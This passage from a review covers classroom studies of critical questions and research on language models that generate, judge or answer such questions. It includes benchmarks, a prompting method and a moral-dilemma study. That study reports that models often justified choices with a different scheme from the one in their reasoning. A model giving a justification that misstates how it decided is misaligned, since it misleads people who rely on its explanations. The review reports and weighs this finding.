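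Surveys at the start and end of the school year suggested that pupils had become more confident about criticising arguments. But pupils can become more confident without becoming more skilled, and many would gain some confidence over a school year anyway. Nussbaum and colleagues also studied interviews, lesson transcripts and samples of pupils' work, but concluded only that discussing the questions "may have benefitted" pupils' writing.

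Only four of the six teachers were confident and skilled enough to include the questions in their lessons. These four tended to find that the questions gave pupils a structure for criticism and made them think harder. Since a third of the teachers didn't use the questions even in a supported project, giving a list of them to a whole school would probably achieve less than these studies suggest.

### Scheme questions or a plain request for objections

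Teachers have little reason to spend several lessons on schemes and their questions if simply telling students to think of objections and answer them works equally well. The table shows how far the three studies with the clearest comparisons test this possibility. For Song and Ferretti, it covers only the two groups that had lessons.

| Study | What both sides of the comparison did | What only the students with critical questions did |
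|---|---|---|
| Song and Ferretti | Learned to revise essays with the help of schemes | Asked and answered the schemes' critical questions |
| Wissinger | Discussed the same documents and learned to answer the other side in essays | Learned two schemes and discussed their questions, instead of reading questions |
| Nussbaum and colleagues' seminar | Wrote arguments, counterarguments and a conclusion based on both | Used questions about consequences |

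None of these designs compares a scheme's questions with a general request for objections that takes the same amount of time. The seminar comes closest, because students with the plain diagram were asked for counterarguments. But the box gave the other students an extra task, and a box with a general prompt, such as "How could someone disagree with this?", might have had the same effect.

Nussbaum's methods have moved from general questions to specific ones and back. His 2008 diagram asked students which side was stronger and whether there was a compromise or a creative solution, questions that apply to any dispute. Nussbaum and Edwards used questions related to schemes, as did the seminar study, before the science projects adopted the general list. In *Critical Integrative Argumentation* (2020), Nussbaum describes an earlier change of aim, from helping students produce counterarguments and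 replies to teaching them questions for judging how strong an argument is. That is a good reason to teach critical questions of some kind, but it doesn't establish whether they should depend on the scheme.

The specific and general approaches might well produce different objections. Students asked for objections to the ban on cars in the city centre will probably say that it would inconvenience drivers. A student who asks what other people will do may think of the extra traffic on the ring road. A simple count would treat the two objections as equal, even though the second student has found a weakness in the councillor's main reason for the ban.

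A fair experiment would give two groups the same lessons, practice and time, and vary only the prompt. One group would use the scheme's critical questions and the other a plain request for objections. Both would then judge arguments in which the researchers had planted faults, some in familiar schemes and some in new ones. The researchers would record which faults each group found and how often it rejected sound arguments, since students can learn to object to everything.

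The experiment would have to be large, because the difference between two kinds of useful prompt is likely to be small. Researchers would need about 175 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Each group would then be nearly six times the size of Song and Ferretti's whole study. Rapanta also calls for research that compares critical questions with other types of question in classroom discussion.

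One fault to plant is disagreement between experts, which hardly anyone mentioned in the interviews by Schellens and colleagues. If students who are simply asked for objections also miss it, but students given Walton's list notice it, the list is worth including in the lesson.

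## Language models that ask and answer critical questions

People can learn to ask critical questions, but the lessons take weeks and their effects may not last. A language model can write critical questions about someone's argument in seconds, though the questions have to be good. Researchers have also put critical questions to the models themselves. For this to be useful, answering the questions has to improve the models' reasoning or at least show how good it is.

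### Questions from templates and from models

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, suggested that models could help fight misinformation by asking questions instead of refuting claims. To refute a claim, a model needs up-to-date facts and may invent some, but it can ask what the evidence is without knowing the answer. An earlier chatbot had made its users better at spotting fallacies by asking them critical questions, but it took those questions from a prepared database.

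Calvo Figueras and Agerri compared two ways of producing questions about 21 contributions to American election debates and the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. Annotators had already labelled the arguments in these texts by scheme. In the first method, people filled in the blanks in Walton's question templates by hand, which produced 129 questions. For example, Donald Trump said that people were pouring into the country and that Americans were losing their jobs. This is an argument from cause to effect, so one question was how strong the generalisation is that immigration leads to job losses. In the second method, two small models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, wrote 495 questions without templates.

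Only 137 of the models' questions (28 per cent) were relevant to the text and had an answer that could make one of its arguments less acceptable. Some applied to several arguments, which gave 207 question-argument pairs. Of these, 52 matched a template question and 155 did not. The models therefore missed at least 77 of the 129 template questions.

| What the question asks about | From templates (129) | From models (207) |
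|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 31 | 55 |
| Relation between premises and conclusion | 35 | 43 |
| Consequences | 14 | 35 |
| Definitions | 0 | 34 |
| Exceptions | 23 | 7 |
| The source | 14 | 6 |
| Alternatives | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 6 | 20 |

The models seldom generated questions about exceptions or sources. Such questions depend on the type of argument, so a scheme's own list should help most with them. The models often generated questions about what a word means, which Walton's lists never include. For example, one model questioned a speaker on *Moral Maze* about how to define and measure "sufficient surpluses".

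The comparison was slightly uneven because only the models' questions had to pass a validity test. Calvo Figueras and Agerri assumed that any template question that made sense was valid. Both models are also long out of date.

### What makes a question useful

A year later, *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) presented a much larger collection of 4,976 questions about 220 texts. Some questions came from Walton's templates and others from Llama 3. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each one as useful, unhelpful or invalid. The answer to a useful question could challenge an argument in the text. An unhelpful question is valid, but its answer is unlikely to do that. An invalid question has one of five faults. The examples below are invented and concern Dr Rao's verdict on the water.

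| Label | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge the argument. | Did Dr Rao test the water? |
| Unhelpful | Everyone knows the answer. | Can unsafe water make people ill? |
| Invalid | It attributes a view to the speaker that she doesn't hold. | Why should people trust only toxicologists? |
| Invalid | It is unrelated to the text. | Should the town build a swimming pool? |
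| Invalid | It introduces a new concept. | Is bottled water bad for the environment? |
| Invalid | It would fit any text. | What assumptions does the argument make? |
| Invalid | It only tests reading comprehension. | What is Dr Rao's profession? |

About 61 per cent of the questions were useful, 23 per cent unhelpful and 16 per cent invalid. In the last round of trials, two annotators agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

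The rule against new concepts stops models from changing the subject, but it could also exclude some of the best objections. "Has anyone fallen ill after drinking the water?" introduces illness, which the neighbour never mentioned. A strict annotator might call the question invalid, although the sick families are the strongest evidence against her conclusion.

To test a model, Calvo Figueras and Agerri have it write three questions about each of 34 texts and count the share that are useful. For each question, another program looks for a labelled question that asks for the same information and copies its label, so people don't have to judge every new question. A question with no match counts as not useful, which makes the scores slightly too low.

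Eleven models scored between 41.8 and 56.7 per cent, averaged over three ways of matching the questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. The test texts were harder than the rest, as only 43 per cent of their original labelled questions were useful, compared with 67 per cent for the other texts. Picking three of those labelled questions at random would therefore have scored about 43 per cent, and the best models did not beat that by a wide margin. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are of little use in judging the much stronger models of late 2026. HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, runs the *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, where anyone can test a newer system on the same task.

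A high score doesn't guarantee a good set of questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly generated questions about what evidence supported a claim, but still ranked first because those questions challenged claims worth challenging. Three such questions about Dr Rao could earn full marks without covering Dr Rao's field, honesty or agreement with other experts. A householder who relied on them would have fewer questions than Walton's list provides, and would still miss most of what she had already overlooked.

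Models were also poor at recognising good questions. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave three models the annotators' guidelines and asked them to label questions directly, the models' agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1.

### A questioner and a judge

Thirteen teams entered a 2025 competition that used the same test texts. The winning system, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), used two models. A questioner model wrote eight questions about each text, four with the text's schemes in the prompt and four without, and a judge model chose the best three.

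They designed the system for small models that can run on a student's laptop, but their best entry used GPT-4o, a much larger model, in both roles. It scored 50.0 per cent in the automatic marking, while the version with two small models scored 36.3 per cent. People then marked the questions that the program couldn't match, which raised the winning score to 67.6 per cent.

The judge improved the selection of questions less than the design suggests. In trials with small models, 59.3 per cent of the questions it chose were useful, compared with 55.9 per cent for a random choice from the same eight. A perfect judge would have reached 93.5 per cent, so the questioner was writing enough good questions but the judge was failing to pick them. This is consistent with models' poor results in labelling questions directly.

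Favero and colleagues also tested whether schemes helped, using 79 texts and six questions per prompt.

| What the prompts contained | Useful questions after the judge's choice |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All the text's schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
| A separate prompt for each scheme | 51.6% |
| Questions written with and without schemes, merged | 62.4% |

Using schemes alone did not improve the results, and going through them one at a time made the results worse. The merged set gave the best results, and 81 per cent of the questions the judge chose from it came from the prompt with schemes. But the judge had also read the schemes and may have preferred questions that resembled them.

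The merged set also gave the judge twelve questions to choose from instead of six. The larger number may not explain the gain, because eight questions without schemes did no better than six, but nobody tested twelve without schemes. The gain is also small, at about 11 questions out of 237. When the team ran the same arrangement three times on the whole collection from which the 79 texts came, it averaged only 57.2 per cent.

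Other entries also leave it unclear whether the schemes themselves help. Three of the four best teams gave their systems the scheme labels, but those teams differed from the rest in other ways too. Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025), in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, had a model fill in the scheme's premises and conclusion before it wrote questions, which adds both a scheme and a round of reasoning. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Tdnguyen at CQs-Gen 2025*, found that prompting models to reason step by step clearly improved their questions. Some of the apparent benefit of schemes could therefore come from the extra reasoning.

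All these systems used scheme labels supplied by people. Outside a competition, a program would have to identify the schemes itself, and models have done this badly in tests.

*CRITICS* (Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project of the same name that plans to bring critical questions into science teaching. The project will translate scientific papers into Basque, French, German and Lithuanian, turn them into teaching materials, and assess students' answers with automatically written critical questions and feedback. The team will work with 500 assessments from higher education that teachers have already marked. The project has three years of funding but no results yet. It intends to have language models judge the questions, which the models in the 2025 benchmark couldn't do, and to compare their verdicts with people's. No one in this line of work has shown that reading a model's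 questions makes students better at asking their own.

### Putting the questions to a model's own reasoning

*Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) presents a four-step method that uses critical questions to make a model check its reasoning before it answers.

1. The model reads a problem and plans its reasoning as premises and conclusions, without giving an answer.
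2. It answers eight questions about the plan. They ask, for example, whether the premises rest on evidence or accepted facts, whether the logical connections are valid, and whether the conclusion is plausible.
3. If at least seven answers are positive, the model goes on to the last step. If not, it starts again with a new plan. After five failed rounds, five positive answers are enough, and after ten the model goes on regardless.
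4. The model follows the plan and gives its answer.

In one puzzle, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question was whether it followed that bananas cost more than both. Llama 3.1 answered "false" without the four steps, but correctly answered "true" with them.

Castagna and colleagues tested the method on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the reasoning and mathematics problems in MT-Bench. The models did better with the method than on their own or with the instruction "Let's think step by step". When the researchers left out the second and third steps, so that the models only planned and answered, results were worse.

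That last comparison shows that the checking helped, but it doesn't show that the questions did, because removing the two steps also took away up to nine chances for the model to make a new plan. A fairer control would tell the model to "check your plan and correct any mistakes" and allow it the same number of rounds. Castagna and colleagues themselves attribute the gain to giving the model more "time to think".

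The experiment also gives no evidence about Walton's schemes, because its eight questions are based on Toulmin's model. They are the same for every problem and resemble the general lists more than the questions for expert opinion or analogy. In logic puzzles and mathematics, the conclusion usually has to follow strictly, so presumptive schemes would be of little use. Many newer models already reason at length before they answer, so the gain seen in the 2024 models may not carry over to them.

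### Cross-examining models about moral choices

Critical questions matched to an argument's scheme have a clearer purpose when there is no agreed answer. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas in which neither option was plainly better, to test how well each model could defend its choice.

Each model produced some reasoning, then a verdict with a justification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main scheme in each text, usually from a list of 13, and reworded that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma. The model under test answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then scored the answers for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, one by one and as a whole. In the table, a defence scores 0 if it did not meet the criteria, 0.5 if it partly met them and 1 if it fully met them.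 A defence fails if it got the lowest mark on any criterion.

| Model | Average score | Failed defences | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
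| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

GPT-5.4's developer encrypts the model's reasoning, so the figures for GPT-5.4 cover only its justifications. Llama's figures partly result from a formatting problem, because the model often failed to mark where its answer began.

The models almost never gave irrelevant answers. Nearly all the answers that failed did so because they were insufficient. Weak defences contained more words like "might" and "perhaps". Under questioning, the models seldom contradicted themselves and more often weakened their original claim.

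That makes Claude's failure rate hard to interpret. Weakening a claim can be evasive, but it is also a reasonable response to a question that exposes a real problem. Under this scoring, the councillor might have lost marks for exempting disabled drivers from the car ban. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

Another difficulty is that both judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, were also being tested. They agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether a defence had failed, but failures were rare, and two judges who each rejected 18 per cent of defences at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time. They disagreed on 29 per cent of Claude's defences, although GPT-5.4 found these insufficient about as often as Claude did. People settled the disagreements.

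Models justified at least a fifth of their decisions with a different scheme from the one in their reasoning. The argument from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications, mostly replacing reasoning from values. If this is right, someone who reads only the justification is misled about how the model decided. But one model assigned all the labels, and the two schemes overlap (the councillor's argument for the car ban fits both), so some of the apparent switches may be arbitrary choices between labels.

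The study is the first test of models' moral judgement to measure in this way how well they answer critical questions. It didn't give any model a general list of questions for comparison, so it doesn't show that matching the questions to the argumentation scheme matters.

### Scoring the share of questions answered

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a standard record of an AI system's reasoning. The system could not store a memory or approve a plan until it had written such a record. One of the scores in it is the coverage of critical questions:

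coverage = applicable questions answered ÷ applicable questions

Their example is the argument that schools should fund music to raise mathematics scores because students who take music lessons do better in mathematics. It combines two schemes, correlation to cause and practical reasoning. For the first, they ask whether a third factor such as family income explains both, whether students who are good at mathematics are more likely to take up music, and whether scores would still rise if a school gave lessons to everyone. For the second, they ask about alternatives, such as mathematics tutoring, and about side effects. The argument contains no answer to any of these five questions, so its coverage is 0.

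The record then contains three separate verdicts. The correlation is provisionally acceptable if the data support it. The causal claim remains undecided until there is better evidence, such as an experiment that assigns lessons at random. The recommendation fails as stated, though a school might still fund music for its own sake.

Separating the three claims is helpful, but the coverage score is crude. It weights every question equally, so an argument scores 0.8 when four of its five questions are answered, even if the unanswered one is fatal. The score also depends on the length of the list and is undefined for schemes with no critical questions. It would miss the sick families, as the lists do.

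All of this is a proposal. Chang and Chang say their contribution is the format of the record, and they leave experiments to later work. Their planned benchmark would compare the full procedure with a model that writes the record in a single pass, which could show whether the separate stages are worthwhile. *TRACE* (2026) describes an unrelated method with the same name, which labels each sentence of a language model's reasoning with elements from Toulmin's model of argument.

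### Training models to reconstruct arguments

The best evidence that an argument's structure helps a model, beyond giving it more text to learn from, comes from training and involves no critical questions. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a program that rewrites an argument as a list of premises, including unstated ones, and a conclusion. A language model drafts the list, and a logic program tests whether the conclusion follows and removes premises it doesn't need. Another check tests whether the list is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises, and the model tries again if the list fails.

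The program always produces a valid argument unless the original contains a formal fallacy. But it may do so just by adding a conditional from the premises to the conclusion, so the usefulness of the lists depends on the checks on faithfulness to the original.

Ryu and colleagues used the program to reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers and language models. About 41 per cent of the premises in the reconstructions were unstated in the originals. The researchers trained small models on most of the reconstructions, leaving out the fallacious arguments, and then on seven tasks, including rating arguments, choosing the right warrant and judging legal arguments. Other copies of the models had different training first, for the same total number of steps. The table gives the average over the seven tasks, calculated from the published scores, which mix accuracy and F1.

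| Training before the seven tasks | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| The arguments without any analysis | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| The arguments with ordinary written analyses | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| AAAC, an earlier reconstruction collection | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| EntailmentBank, another earlier collection | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| The new reconstructions | 67.2 | 68.8 |

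The models in the third row also trained on analyses of arguments, of about the same length but with no set structure, and did slightly worse than models with no such training. So the gain of 2 to 4 points in the last row doesn't come just from training on more analysis. It may partly come from better training examples, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reconstructions with the help of the checks, while a Qwen model wrote the ordinary analyses without them. Reconstructions by the same Qwen model helped less than Claude's.

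The gains were uneven. The smaller model improved by 11 points on legal arguments but by less than half a point on deciding which of two arguments was more convincing. In another experiment, Ryu and colleagues gave the training, but no practice on the seven tasks, to models that could already follow instructions. One of these models got almost 4 points worse at legal arguments.

Training on fallacious arguments made models worse at the tasks, probably because the tasks contain few fallacies. This is a reason to be cautious about the term "critical thinking" here, since a critic most needs to be able to handle bad arguments.

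The study also tests Walton's catalogue directly, which is rare. One version of the program used his 60 types of argument, and the main version used only four: deduction, induction, abduction and analogy. A language model judged which version reconstructed the same arguments more faithfully. Leaving out ties, it preferred the version with Walton's types 46.5 per cent of the time, so the four broad types worked about as well as his 60 for writing out what an argument assumes.
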